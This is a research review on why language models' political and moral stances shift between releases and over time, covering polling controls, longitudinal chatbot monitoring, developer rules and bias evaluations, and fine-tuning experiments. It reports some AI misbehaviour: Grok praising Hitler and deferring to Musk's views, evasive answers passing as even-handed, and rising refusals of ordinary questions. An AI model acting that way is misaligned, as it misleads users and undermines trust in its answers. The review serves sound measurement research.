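Questions on which public opinion has been flat for decades are useful as controls. *Sexual morality* (Downey, 2026) examined four General Social Survey questions about sex. Nearly everyone says adultery is wrong, and that share has barely changed in more than 50 years, while opposition to same-sex relations fell by almost 50 points in the 30 years after 1990. If a new release is more permissive about both, a change in public opinion can't explain the shift on adultery. These questions could also help interpret comparisons like the one with the World Values Survey. If a model matches recent opinion better only where opinion liberalized, and not where it stalled or reversed, the most likely reason is that the model is liberal.

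Reversals in public opinion that go against a model's usual leaning are the most informative, but few are large. In one reported by Gallup, the share of Americans who considered changing one's gender morally acceptable fell from 46 percent in 2021 to 38 percent in 2026. A liberal model with a fixed stance would fit the 2021 figure better, while a new release that followed the public would be less accepting than earlier ones.

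Even an eight-point change in public opinion is hard to detect in a model's answers. An assistant that gives the same verdict in 99 of 100 attempts may keep giving it while the public shifts by that much. Testing base models, or asking for ratings on a fine scale, would make small shifts easier to detect. The newer release also learns from much of the same older text as its predecessor, so its stance would probably shift less than the public's even if it follows what people write. Public opinion has changed more over decades, and researchers could study those larger changes with vintage models, which learn only from text written before a chosen date.

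People who write for the web are also not a random sample of the public. In 2024, according to Ghenis, 43 percent of Americans in the lowest quarter by income said same-sex relations are not wrong at all, compared with 67 percent in the highest. If the people who write most did not change their minds, a model's answers could match its training text and still miss a reversal in the polls. That mismatch would be evidence against the idea that models follow public opinion, but not against the idea that new text changes their stances.

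### A model's own answer and its estimate of the public

Ghenis's study tests only models' estimates of public opinion, which can change while their own answers stay the same. He gave models past results from the General Social Survey and asked them to predict a later one. GPT-4o, whose training cutoff was October 2023, was given the figures for same-sex relations up to 2021 and told to act as a social scientist in that year. It predicted 69 percent for 2024, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 66 to 72. NORC's *America’s Social Mirror* (2025) dates the fieldwork to between April and December 2024, so the model could not have seen the result, which was 55 percent. The forecast is weak evidence of GPT-4o's own view of same-sex relations. It may also be weak evidence of what was in its training text, because extending a straight line through the 2018 and 2021 figures in the prompt gives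 67 percent.

An older model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, with a training cutoff of September 2021, predicted the 2024 results of 16 questions from figures that ended in 2010. Its average error was 6.4 percentage points, compared with 9.2 for a forecast of no change. It got the direction of change right on 14 of the 16 questions according to Ghenis's table, although his text gives 15. It usually predicted too little change. In 2010, for example, 34 percent of Americans said the government spent too little on racial issues. The model predicted 37 percent for 2024, but the actual share had already reached 56 percent in 2018, three years before the model's cutoff. Ghenis worries that the model may have learned some later results in training, but if it did, they apparently had little effect here.

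These two models' cutoffs are two years apart, but comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of newer text. They forecast from different starting years, and the figures in the prompts seem to have influenced their forecasts more than anything they learned in training. GPT-4o's training text ran until five months after Gallup's May 2023 poll recorded the drop in acceptance, but its forecast shows no sign of the drop, perhaps because the prompt set the date to 2021.

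A better comparison would give neither release any figures. A researcher would ask each one, in separate conversations, whether same-sex relations are wrong and what share of Americans currently say they are not wrong at all. The estimate of that share would help show whether the model had learned from the new text, and so how to interpret its answer to the first question.

If a newer release's estimate of public opinion falls from about 61 percent to about 55 but its own answer stays the same, it has learned of the change in opinion without adopting it. If neither changes, the new text may have contained too little on the subject to affect either, so the unchanged stance is weak evidence about the effect of new data. If both fall, the result is consistent with a model that follows public opinion, but the developer may also have revised its rules on the subject over the same period. If only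 the model's own answer changes, revised post-training is a more likely cause than new data.

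## Repeated questioning of deployed chatbots over weeks and months

A chatbot's answers can change from one week to the next, while surveys come years apart and releases usually months apart. Researchers can find out when the answers changed by asking the same questions every day or every week, which helps them narrow down the cause.

In an early study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the OpinionQA questions to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 chose an answer to 97.6 percent of the questions in March but only 22.1 percent in June. For example, the March snapshot answered that the United States would become less important in the world, while the June snapshot replied that, as an AI, it had no personal opinions. GPT-3.5 still answered almost every question in June, but 27 percent of its answers had changed. When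 Chen and colleagues ran each GPT-3.5 snapshot twice, 2.8 percent of the March answers and 7.0 percent of the June answers differed between runs, so chance explains only a small part of the change.

They suspect that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions in general, including the instruction to pick the best single option. In another test, when they told it not to say "sorry" or "as an AI model", it complied 74 percent of the time in March and 19 percent in June. If they are right, the lower answer rate was partly a side effect of this decline and not a decision about politics. OpenAI may also have made GPT-4 more cautious on purpose. Of 100 questions that a chatbot should not answer directly, GPT-4 answered 21 percent in March and 5 percent in June, while GPT-3.5 went from 2 to 8 percent. Newer text is unlikely to have caused these opposite changes, because both models presumably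 learned from much the same web.

A change in output format can also be mistaken for a more serious change. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as written fell from 52 percent for the March snapshot to 10 percent for the June one. After Chen and colleagues removed the extra text around the code, June's share rose to 70 percent, while March's stayed at 52. A questionnaire script that expects a single letter would have the same problem if a model started adding explanations.

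### Daily questions during the 2024 election

Testing a model on only two dates can't show whether a change was sudden, gradual or temporary. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) questioned 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024 for *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*. They wrote 573 questions about the candidates, the issues, the voting process and the possible outcomes, and put each in 22 versions, making 12,606 prompts. Some versions began with a statement such as "I am a Democrat". The project collected over 16 million responses, according to *Peering inside political AI*, a summary from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL. That is about 105 full rounds of the prompts per model.

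The researchers separated "endogenous" questions, whose answers should stay much the same from July to November, from "exogenous" ones, whose answers may reflect developments in the campaign. Some models had no internet access, and the researchers gave others a search tool. If an offline model changes its answer to an endogenous question by more than the noise floor, the news can't be responsible, so the developer has probably changed the model or the system around it. If a model with search changes only its answers to exogenous questions, it has probably just found newer articles.

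Cen and colleagues measured change by converting each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They found both gradual drift and abrupt shifts. Some of the shifts coincided with announced updates, while others had no known explanation. The changes were often mild but persisted across questions. The researchers did not trace the shifts to specific causes, but they suggest that developers may have adjusted their safeguards after debates or scandals.

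Embeddings are better at detecting changes in a response than changes in its stance. If a chatbot adds a reminder to check official sources, the embedding of its response will change even if its position doesn't. The embedding may hardly change when the answer switches from "yes" to "no", because the rest of the text can stay the same.

The models rated all the candidates similarly on the adjective "weak", despite heavy media coverage of Joe Biden's age and health. Cen and colleagues think this may point to a safeguard on the subject. If so, post-training or a filter kept a common theme in the news out of the models' answers.

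### A small shift to the right

*Changing Tunes* put 200 questions on 12 political topics to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI every week for 36 weeks. The models generally stayed neutral, but their answers drifted, increasingly to the right. The shifts were small overall but larger for some topics and models, and they often coincided with new releases. The models also hedged more over time. If they leaned left at the start, the hedging could account for part of the shift, because answering less often can pull the average towards the center even if the models reverse none of their answers.

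The questions came from real changes in regulation, so some of the relevant facts may also have changed during the 36 weeks. A release trained on reports of a new tariff's results may assess tariffs differently from one trained only on forecasts. In that case, the newer text would have changed the model's knowledge more than its values.

### Refusals that came and went

A change may also last only a week. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, describe early results from AI Watchman, their system that asks language models about hundreds of topics every week. In August 2025, during the attacks on Gaza, GPT-4.1 may have started to refuse many more prompts about Israel. A month later, while the Texas legislature debated a bill to restrict abortion medication, GPT-5 refused more prompts about abortion, but its refusal rate returned to normal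 a week later. Metaxa and Engler say such changes may reflect a company's internal policy decisions, but that the timing can't prove it.

The coincidence with the news is weaker evidence than it seems. If a system tests 300 topics every week for a year, chance alone will produce about 16 jumps of a size expected only once in 1,000 tests. There is also nearly always news about abortion or Israel, so a jump on either subject will usually coincide with an event.

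If the abortion spike was real, its short duration is a better clue to its cause than the debate in Texas. Neither new pretraining data nor a new round of post-training is likely to come and go within a week. A developer can much more easily switch a filter or a system prompt on and off, or temporarily route some prompts to another model.

### Twice a day for 30 days

Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, questioned chatbots through their consumer interfaces from 13 September to 12 October 2026. He tested five configurations: Mistral's chatbot, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two levels of reasoning effort. Twice a day, each configuration rated the long-term effect on the United States of 40 presidential actions, from Barack Obama's first term to Donald Trump's second, on a scale from −5 to 5. Each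 also rated the benefit of 15 hypothetical reforms from 1 to 5. Every run took place in a new temporary chat so that earlier conversations could not influence it, and the runs produced 16,500 judgments in total.

The prompt asked for judgments based on evidence, so the scores mix beliefs about the facts with political stances. All five systems gave positive average scores to the actions of Obama and Biden and negative ones to those of both Trump administrations. When Vasilyev compared two systems' scores for the same action on the same day, the scores had opposite signs in only about 4 percent of cases.

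His main measure is the average difference between two scores for the same item, ignoring direction.

| Comparison of scores for presidential actions | Average difference in points | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Same system, same day | 0.27 to 0.39 | Mistral, 0.55 |
| Same system, 25 days apart | 0.46 to 0.62 | Mistral, about 1.0 |
| Different systems, same day | 0.67 to 0.88 | The two Opus settings, 0.38 |

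Most of the difference between scores 25 days apart was already present after one day. Vasilyev listed the actions in a new random order each day but used the same order for both runs of a day. Scores from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than scores from the same day. One more day of news should hardly matter for actions that are months or years old, so he attributes this extra difference mostly to the new order, although his design can't fully separate the effect of order from that of news. A comparison over time should therefore use the difference between consecutive days as its noise floor, because the same-day difference is small enough that even one day would appear to bring a change.

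As the gap between responses grew from 1 day to 25 days, the difference rose by only another 0.06 to 0.14 points for all systems except Mistral's. For the hypothetical reforms, the difference rose by less or not at all.

This growth somewhat understates how far the average score for an item moved. If a chatbot gives an action a 3 in 80 percent of runs and a 4 in the rest, two runs differ by 0.32 points on average. If it later gives a 4 in 40 percent of runs, its average score rises by 0.20, but the average difference between an old run and a new one is 0.44, an increase of 0.12. But because the measure ignores direction, it can also grow when some scores rise and others fall, even if the chatbot hasn't moved left or right overall.

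### Three changes behind the same names

The average drift was slow, but there were also several sudden changes. Vasilyev identified three, which users could see little or no sign of in the interface. In the table, the size of a score is its distance from zero, so a smaller size means a milder judgment in either direction.

| System | Days affected | Average size of action scores | Average reform score | Average comment length in characters |
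|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18–21 and 23–24 September | Little change | 3.67 to 3.41 | 71.0 to 82.5 |
| Mistral | From 27 September | 3.20 to 2.50 | 3.80 to 3.16 | 30.8 to 89.5 (actions only) |
| Claude Opus 5, high effort | Five days from 15 to 21 September | 2.80 to 2.04 | 3.80 to 3.47 | No change |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum effort | The same five days | 2.89 to 1.97 | 3.85 to 3.08 | No change |

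Vasilyev also asked the Claude models for their knowledge cutoff each day. Sonnet 5 usually gave January 2026, but on six days it gave the end of August. On those days it also wrote longer comments, predicted less benefit from the reforms, rated them as less contested, and gave a score of zero to about twice as many actions. On 22 September, in the middle of this period, it gave January again, and its comment length and its ratings of how contested the reforms were returned to normal for that day.

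Vasilyev checked all 475,020 ways of picking six days out of 29, and fewer than one in 10,000 gave as large a difference in comment length as the actual six. This test treats the days as interchangeable, but consecutive days may resemble each other for unrelated reasons, so the true odds are probably less extreme. The single day of normal answers is more convincing, because a slow drift would be unlikely to reverse on the same day as the stated cutoff.

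The episode is weak evidence about the effect of newer text, because a model's stated cutoff is an unreliable guide to its real one. If the Sonnet 5 that answered on those days had really learned from seven more months of writing, its nearly unchanged scores for presidential actions would suggest that the new text made little difference. But a model whose training text ran to the end of August would have had less than three weeks for the rest of its training and testing. The date may have come from a changed system prompt, or the answers from another model with its own post-training. Vasilyev concludes only that users probably got a different model or configuration under the same name. He rules out Sonnet 5.5, whose stated cutoff was June 2026 when it was released on 28 September.

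Mistral's change lasted for the rest of the month. On 27 September, the company moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its chatbot, and the main visible sign was that the incognito mode was now called "Temporary chat". According to Mistral's documentation, the old version used its Magistral reasoning models, but the company doesn't say which model runs the new one. Average confidence in the action scores fell from 4.05 to 2.92 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the scores moved closer to those of the other systems. The noise floor, which is the difference between two runs on the same day, also fell from 0.66 to 0.46 points, so the overall figure of 0.55 doesn't describe either version.

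Opus 5 became more neutral for five days. The share of actions with a score of zero rose from 0.3 to 8.0 percent at high effort and from 2.5 to 14.3 percent at maximum effort. Words such as "uncertain" or "contested" appeared in about twice as many comments. The model's stated cutoff stayed the same, and Anthropic's published system prompt for it had not changed since July. The episode ended on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, but Vasilyev does not know what caused it. Because he had picked out the five days after seeing the data, he also compared all nine days before the release with all the days after it. Of 12 measures, 11 still differed significantly.

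Because of this episode, anyone who tested Opus 5 on 19 September and Opus 5.5 a few days later would have started from an unusually neutral baseline. They might have credited the new release with introducing firmer opinions that Opus 5 normally expressed too. A weekly test run on Wednesdays would have caught the episode on 16 September, but one run on Thursdays would have missed it.

### A fixed identifier, seven weeks later

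Huang found a change even in a fixed snapshot, which should be steadier than a consumer chatbot. In Claude Sonnet 4.6's moral judgments, the bias from the order in which a prompt lists the answer options roughly halved within seven weeks under the same identifier, a change of 0.091 on a scale from −1 to 1. Huang did not identify the cause, but it could lie in the serving layer, since Anthropic promises only that the weights stay fixed.

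Sonnet 4.6 also began refusing to rate two dilemmas about a vet between two rounds of testing. The refusals also depended on the settings. With reasoning off or at low effort, the model refused at least 471 of 480 requests to rate these dilemmas. In the same period, it refused none of them with a fixed reasoning budget of 8,000 tokens.

The stances themselves were more stable. Huang re-sent the same prompts to three other models after some days or weeks and counted how often the answers matched.

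| Model | Time between rounds | Matching answers | Change in average stance (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Four weeks | 97.5% | −0.007 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Two weeks | 98.8% | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3 to 14 days | 85.6% | 0.001 |

About one in seven of Luna's answers changed, but the changes went in both directions and cancelled out. They look more like ordinary randomness than drift, because answers matched slightly more often after about 14 days than after about three. However, the shorter interval covers only 126 answers. A single changed verdict from Luna is therefore very weak evidence of drift, but even a small change in its average over many prompts would be worth investigating.

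The way a request reaches a model can affect its stances more than the passage of time does. Huang first questioned Gemini 3 Flash through a client program that adds its own text to each request, and later without it. The model's stances on the dilemmas differed by an average of 0.335 between the two, on a scale from −1 to 1. Part of this difference may be noise, but a serving layer might shift moral judgments by this much even if the developer doesn't change the model.

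### What the date of a change reveals

While a chatbot runs on the same weights, new writing can affect its answers only through the serving layer, for example through web search. A sudden change in the answers on a day with no announced release therefore suggests a change in the serving layer or an unannounced model update. Such an update could include new pretraining text, so new data remains a possible cause. If the answers soon return to normal, as those of Opus 5 did, a change in the serving layer is the more likely explanation because it is easier to reverse. For example, the router may have briefly sent users to a different model.

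Researchers can test this by questioning a fixed snapshot, without a system prompt or web search, on the same days as the chatbot. If only the chatbot's answers change, the cause is either its serving layer or a switch to another model. If the snapshot's answers change too, the cause is probably their shared infrastructure, unless the developer has broken its promise to keep the snapshot's weights fixed.

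Gradual drift is harder to interpret because it can consist of many small steps. Mistral moved its users to the new chatbot in phases from 14 September. Vasilyev's account changed overnight, but an average over many accounts would have shifted slowly over days or weeks. His drift curve for Mistral also rises steadily, even though it mostly reflects the single step on 27 September, because two days that are further apart are more likely to fall on either side of that date. Web search can produce real gradual drift as newer articles replace older ones. The endogenous questions and offline models in Cen and colleagues' design help to detect this.

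An abrupt shift in a chatbot's answers on the day of a release is good evidence that the release caused it, but some shifts will coincide with releases by chance. OpenAI put new snapshots behind its "chat-latest" alias in four of the 14 weeks between early May and early August 2026. A shift in a random week would have had a 29 percent chance of falling in one of those four, and three independent shifts would all have done so only about 2 percent of the time. *Changing Tunes* found that shifts often coincided with releases, but interpreting that finding requires comparing the number of coincidences with the number expected by chance.

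Even when a shift in a chatbot's answers coincides exactly with a release, the timing can't show whether new data or new post-training caused it, because the release may include both. Regular questioning can at least show which release changed the answers. Weekly conversations about abortion, for example, would have shown which of the releases between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 changed how Grok answers liberal users.

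An abrupt change in a chatbot's answers would be most informative if it came with a release that has the same training cutoff as its predecessor, as Claude Opus 4.8 does with Opus 4.7. Text about later events couldn't explain such a change, so revised post-training would be the more likely cause.

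## What developers say they changed

A developer knows what it changed between two releases without having to infer it from the model's answers. Companies publish some of this information, including training cutoffs, rules for their assistants, results of political tests and, occasionally, system prompts. These disclosures can rule out a cause or show that a company was working on how its model answers political questions, but they rarely show how much the answers changed as a result.

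### Stated cutoffs

The simplest record is the date on which the pretraining text ends. Anthropic gives these dates for five recent Claude models.

| Release | Stated training cutoff | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | January 2026 | Five months later |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | None |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | None |
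| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | Five months later |

Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 both have a training data cutoff of January 2026. If they answer a question about immigration differently, writing from after that date can't be the reason, though a different selection of older text could be. Fable 5 has the same cutoff, but it belongs to a different line of models and may differ from Opus 4.8 in size.

A training cutoff that moved is less informative than one that didn't, because Anthropic may have revised the post-training at the same time. The cutoff date also doesn't show how much text from the added months was used in training. A small amount is one reason a model's effective cutoff can be earlier than its stated one. One could compare how much stances changed between versions when the cutoff moved and when it didn't. If the changes were equally large, newer text would probably not be the main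 cause, though four version changes are far too few to settle the question.

### One rule in four editions

OpenAI's Model Spec is the best public record of how a company's instructions on contested questions have changed. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls it a formal framework for model behavior. One of the Spec's rules is titled "Assume an objective point of view".

In the first edition of its Model Spec, from May 2024, OpenAI (2024) told the assistant to have no personal opinions and no agenda to change the user's mind. OpenAI also told it to present the strongest case for each viewpoint on subjects with several, and to give more attention to those with more support.

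The following February, OpenAI (2025) replaced the general ban on opinions with separate instructions for different kinds of questions. On a moral question such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the assistant should generally describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. But it should clearly state that slavery, genocide and other fundamental violations of human rights are wrong. Under another rule, "No topic is off limits", refusing to discuss a polarizing subject counts as pursuing an agenda.

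The April edition from OpenAI (2025) kept this wording. By October, OpenAI (2025) had added that the assistant should describe less mainstream cultural, religious or political traditions respectfully and in context. The assistant may explain that a theory has no factual support, but should not condemn it wholesale or try to persuade the user. In ChatGPT, other companies' customizations must not introduce bias.

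A model that follows the February edition would probably answer firmly on slavery, present both sides on euthanasia, and refuse less often than before. A study that groups refusals with two-sided answers, as many do, would miss the drop in refusals. A model that follows the October edition might speak more mildly about traditional institutions. On a political questionnaire, this could look like a move away from progressive positions, even though the rule doesn't mention left or right.

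It is hard to connect a change in the written rules to a change in the model. According to *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions*, an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, OpenAI said in 2024 only that it would explore how far its models could learn directly from the spec. With the February 2025 edition, OpenAI reported that its models followed the spec significantly better than its best system from the previous May. The company believed that most of the improvement came from better alignment and that some might come from the revised rules. This is about as close as a developer has come to separating the causes of a change, but it is an opinion about the whole spec, not a measurement of political answers. If OpenAI scored both systems against the new edition, the older one would also have lost points for following the old rules.

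Models don't reliably follow their developers' published rules. *SpecEval* (2025) used 2,360 prompts to test 16 models against the rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with language models as judges. GPT-4.1 scored 79 percent on average but did worse on the rule against political manipulation, while OpenAI's models tended to do better at presenting varied political opinions. So a new rule is weak evidence that the next release will answer differently.

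### What Anthropic trains for

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes "character training", a form of reinforcement learning that rewards the model for answers closer to a written list of traits. One trait has Claude provide information or discuss different perspectives on abortion rights, gun control and immigration without giving an opinion. Another has it acknowledge the importance of traditional values alongside more progressive views. A third has it try to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal.

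The list clearly shows that Anthropic used post-training to shape its models' political answers. It is much less useful for comparing two releases, because Anthropic has trained models on such traits since early 2024, regularly revises the traits, and doesn't say which versions were trained on which ones.

The traits also don't reliably predict the direction of a change. Anthropic was already using traits of this kind when it released the Claude models that Kirgis tested, yet the newer models gave less weight to loyalty and authority than the older ones. Anyone predicting the change from a commitment to traditional values would have expected the opposite. The traits and the result are compatible, because a trait about discussing cultural change need not affect how harshly a model judges disloyalty.

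### Developers' own political tests

Anthropic's evaluation uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from US politics. Each pair contains the same kind of task for opposite sides, such as writing a persuasive essay for each party's healthcare policy. A grading model checks whether the two answers are equally helpful, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the tested model refused.

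Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 percent for even-handedness, and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 percent. That gap is not evidence of a change, especially since Anthropic warns that results can vary between runs by more than the confidence intervals suggest. The models differed more in how often they acknowledged opposing views, which Opus did in 46 percent of answers and Sonnet in 35 percent. Anthropic first published Sonnet's figure as 28 percent and corrected it eleven days later. The two models also come from different lines, so the difference may have little to do with when they were released.

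The scores don't isolate the effect of post-training, because the Claude models were tested with the claude.ai system prompt, which Anthropic had recently updated with instructions on political even-handedness. Anthropic says the system prompt can make a substantial difference. GPT-5 (89 percent) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (97 percent) were tested without one.

The October 2025 evaluation by OpenAI compares a company's newer models with its older ones more directly. Its roughly 500 prompts cover 100 topics, with five questions on each: a neutral one, a mildly slanted one from either side, and an emotionally charged one from either side. On immigration, the charged liberal question complains of "racist border militarization" and the charged conservative one of an invasion. A grading model scores each answer from 0 to 1, where a lower score means less bias. It looks for five faults:

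- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing without a good reason

OpenAI reports worst-case political bias scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and scores about 30 percent lower for GPT-5. That would put GPT-5 between 0.07 and 0.10, depending on which model is the baseline. o3 came out about a year after GPT-4o but scored worse, so the scores did not improve steadily. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias, but it attributes this partly to how rarely users ask politically slanted questions.

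The scores don't measure left-right position, but strongly charged liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity more than strongly charged conservative ones did, and GPT-5 stayed more objective than its predecessors on charged prompts. If much of that improvement came on the liberal prompts, outside studies might record it as a move away from the left. Aksoy and colleagues found such a move in OpenAI's newer models.

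OpenAI says it built the evaluation to "test and train" its models, so a lower score was an explicit goal of training. The company doesn't say whether it used the evaluation to train GPT-5, which had come out two months earlier. If it did, some of the gain may be specific to these prompts and this grader; otherwise, something else lowered the score. To measure how much the political training contributed, OpenAI would have to compare GPT-5 with an otherwise identical version that didn't receive that training, and it has published no such comparison.

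OpenAI also used GPT-5 to grade GPT-5, and Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade itself and five other models. Anthropic checked its grader against GPT-5, and the two agreed on even-handedness for 92 percent of the pairs, whereas human graders in a similar evaluation agreed on 85 percent. The overall scores that Claude and GPT-5 gave the models also had a high correlation (0.86), but there were only six models, and one of them, Llama 4, scored far below the rest at 66 percent. A single outlier can produce a high correlation even if the graders disagree about the order of the others.

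Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that when graders disagreed, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers as even-handed although one of them only sounded helpful and didn't engage with the request. A new release can take fewer positions than its predecessor by evading requests in this way, so whether that change counts as bias can depend on the grader.

The companies had reasons to want a good result. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic published its evaluation while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". OpenAI's result has some outside support. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* also scored GPT-5 well above GPT-4o, though most of that gain had disappeared by GPT-5.2.

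### Grok's system prompts in 2025

xAI publishes Grok's system prompts, which makes it possible to connect particular lines to particular answers. The changes did not always reflect company policy. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that an update in February 2025 briefly stopped Grok from naming Donald Trump or Elon Musk, who runs xAI, as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI blamed one employee. In May, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, a member of staff acted alone in adding a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa.

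The July changes followed Musk's complaint that Grok was "parroting legacy media". Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added instructions for Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Several more changes followed within days.

| July 2025 | What changed |
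|---|---|
| By 6 July | Instructions to distrust the media and to make politically incorrect claims |
| After 8 July | xAI withdraws the permission for politically incorrect claims, after Grok praised Hitler |
| 9 July | xAI releases Grok 4 |
| 11 July | Instruction to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media" |
| 15 July | xAI again allows politically incorrect claims |

Grok 4 was released in the middle of these changes, so comparing Grok's public answers from early and late July would mix the effects of the prompt and the model. The release can't have caused the first complaints, though, because users were already accusing Grok of a rightward tilt on 8 July, before Grok 4 came out (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*).

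According to The Decoder, New York Times reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC through xAI's API, adding the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. If the model stayed the same, any difference larger than the random variation in Grok's answers must come from the prompt.

One question was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. With the 16 May prompt, Grok replied that it couldn't say without neutral statistics. With the 6 July prompt, it associated the left with more violent incidents. By 11 July, the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, but it still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* reports that the answers on social issues actually moved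 to the left.

A business version of Grok without these editorial instructions gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. Most of the slant in the public version seems to come from the serving layer. Outsiders can measure this kind of effect even on a closed model by running an old prompt on a model that xAI still offers, but they can't combine old post-training with a new base model.

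A new post by Musk could also have changed Grok's stance while the weights and the prompt stayed the same. xAI explained that Grok 4 reasoned that it had no opinions as an AI and then searched for what Musk or xAI had said (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to The Decoder, nothing in the official prompt told it to consider Musk's views. In mid-July, xAI added the line "Responses must stem from your independent analysis" to the prompt and told Grok not to rely on the stated beliefs of Musk, the company or earlier versions of Grok.

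The published history of Grok's prompts is incomplete. xAI traced the antisemitic posts to an update to the code around the bot. The update was active for 16 hours, and xAI described it as independent of the language model. One of the lines xAI blamed described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison points out that this line doesn't appear in the published prompts, so a test that relies on them can miss instructions that Grok received.

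*Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) describes a test that doesn't depend on such records. A researcher asks a model the same open questions several times on each of two dates, converts the answers into embeddings, and measures how similar the average embeddings for the two dates are. The researcher then repeatedly shuffles the answers to each question between the dates. If fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles produce averages as dissimilar as the real ones, the test reports a change.

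In an experiment with Grok 4 and its real system prompt, the test detected all 37 changed prompts and raised no false alarms in 13 comparisons with an unchanged prompt. Across all the experiments, which also covered two GPT models and Claude Sonnet 4, it missed 10 of 454 changes and raised 5 false alarms in 196 unchanged cases. At the 5 percent threshold, someone who checked an unchanged chatbot every week should expect two or three false alarms a year. The unchanged cases used identical prompts, so the experiments don't show that the test can distinguish a political instruction from one about length or tone.

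## Experiments that change post-training and keep the pretraining fixed

Outside researchers can run an old system prompt on a closed model, but they can't redo its post-training. With an open base model, they can post-train copies in different ways and compare the results. All the copies learned from the same pretraining text, so newer pretraining text can't explain a difference between them.

### How quickly supervised fine-tuning changes a stance

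In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' stances throughout post-training. They fine-tuned four base models, two from Llama-3 (3 and 8 billion parameters) and two from Qwen-3 (4 and 8 billion), each on two public datasets. The English part of WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, supplied about 256,000 training examples. Alpaca supplied about 47,000, written by an older OpenAI model. Both datasets are meant to teach a model to follow instructions, not to give it political views.

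The researchers selected 550 questions that people in 75 countries had written for an earlier project, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. They saved a copy of each model, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals during training. Each checkpoint answered every question five times in free text, and GPT-4o estimated the probabilities that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. The researchers used the averages of these probabilities as the checkpoint's stance on each topic. Two of them checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92 percent.

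*Drift magnitude* is the change in one of these shares over a stage of training:

M = v(end) − v(start)

where v is the share of answers that support, oppose or stay neutral. *Drift time* is the fraction of the training steps that it takes for the share to come within the 95 percent confidence interval of its highest or lowest value. A drift time of 0.5 means that the share got there halfway through.

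On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's neutral share by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. Training on Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 0.01 but the supportive share by 0.15. The change under WildChat may have been even faster than this drift time, because the researchers saved a checkpoint only every 500 steps, about a dozen per run, and 0.09 corresponds to roughly the first one.

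Some of the early drift may not be a change of stance. Each question to the base model had the word "Response:" added, and base models often fail to answer questions properly, so the starting value is the least reliable part of the calculation. Comparing the two fine-tuned models avoids this problem. They started from the same base model, so their neutral shares must have ended up 0.37 apart, and only the fine-tuning data can account for that difference.

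The datasets differ in the same way. Bhatia and colleagues looked for examples in each that resembled their test questions, and classified 72 percent of those in WildChat as neutral and 67 percent of those in Alpaca as supportive. In a sample of WildChat's neutral examples, 62 percent were refusals and the rest were balanced answers. The models fine-tuned on WildChat had apparently learned to refuse from GPT-3.5's responses. A developer who fine-tunes a new release on another model's answers could therefore unintentionally change how often it answers questions about immigration.

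### Preference data with and without a difference in values

After SFT, Bhatia and colleagues trained the models on two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, each with about 61,000 pairs of answers. They compared three methods, PPO, DPO and SimPO. PPO, the classic method, uses a reward model and penalizes the language model for moving away from its SFT version. DPO also uses the SFT version as a reference. SimPO uses no reference model, and its training signal quickly weakens once the preferred answer is more likely than the rejected one by a fixed margin.

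The researchers conclude that preference optimization changed stances little or not at all. This fits their results on abortion, where training on UltraFeedback raised the supportive share by 0.05 to 0.11, but it is too strong for climate change, where PPO raised support for action by 0.20 and SimPO by 0.27. Both of these increases are larger than the effect of training on Alpaca on support for immigration.

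Standard preference data usually has a weak effect on a model's stances because the preferred and rejected answers tend to take the same position. When the researchers estimated the stance of both answers in each pair, they found that most pairs took similar stances and differed mainly in length, tone or style. For example, if both answers favor immigration and annotators prefer the clearer one, the model learns to write more clearly rather than to change its position on immigration.

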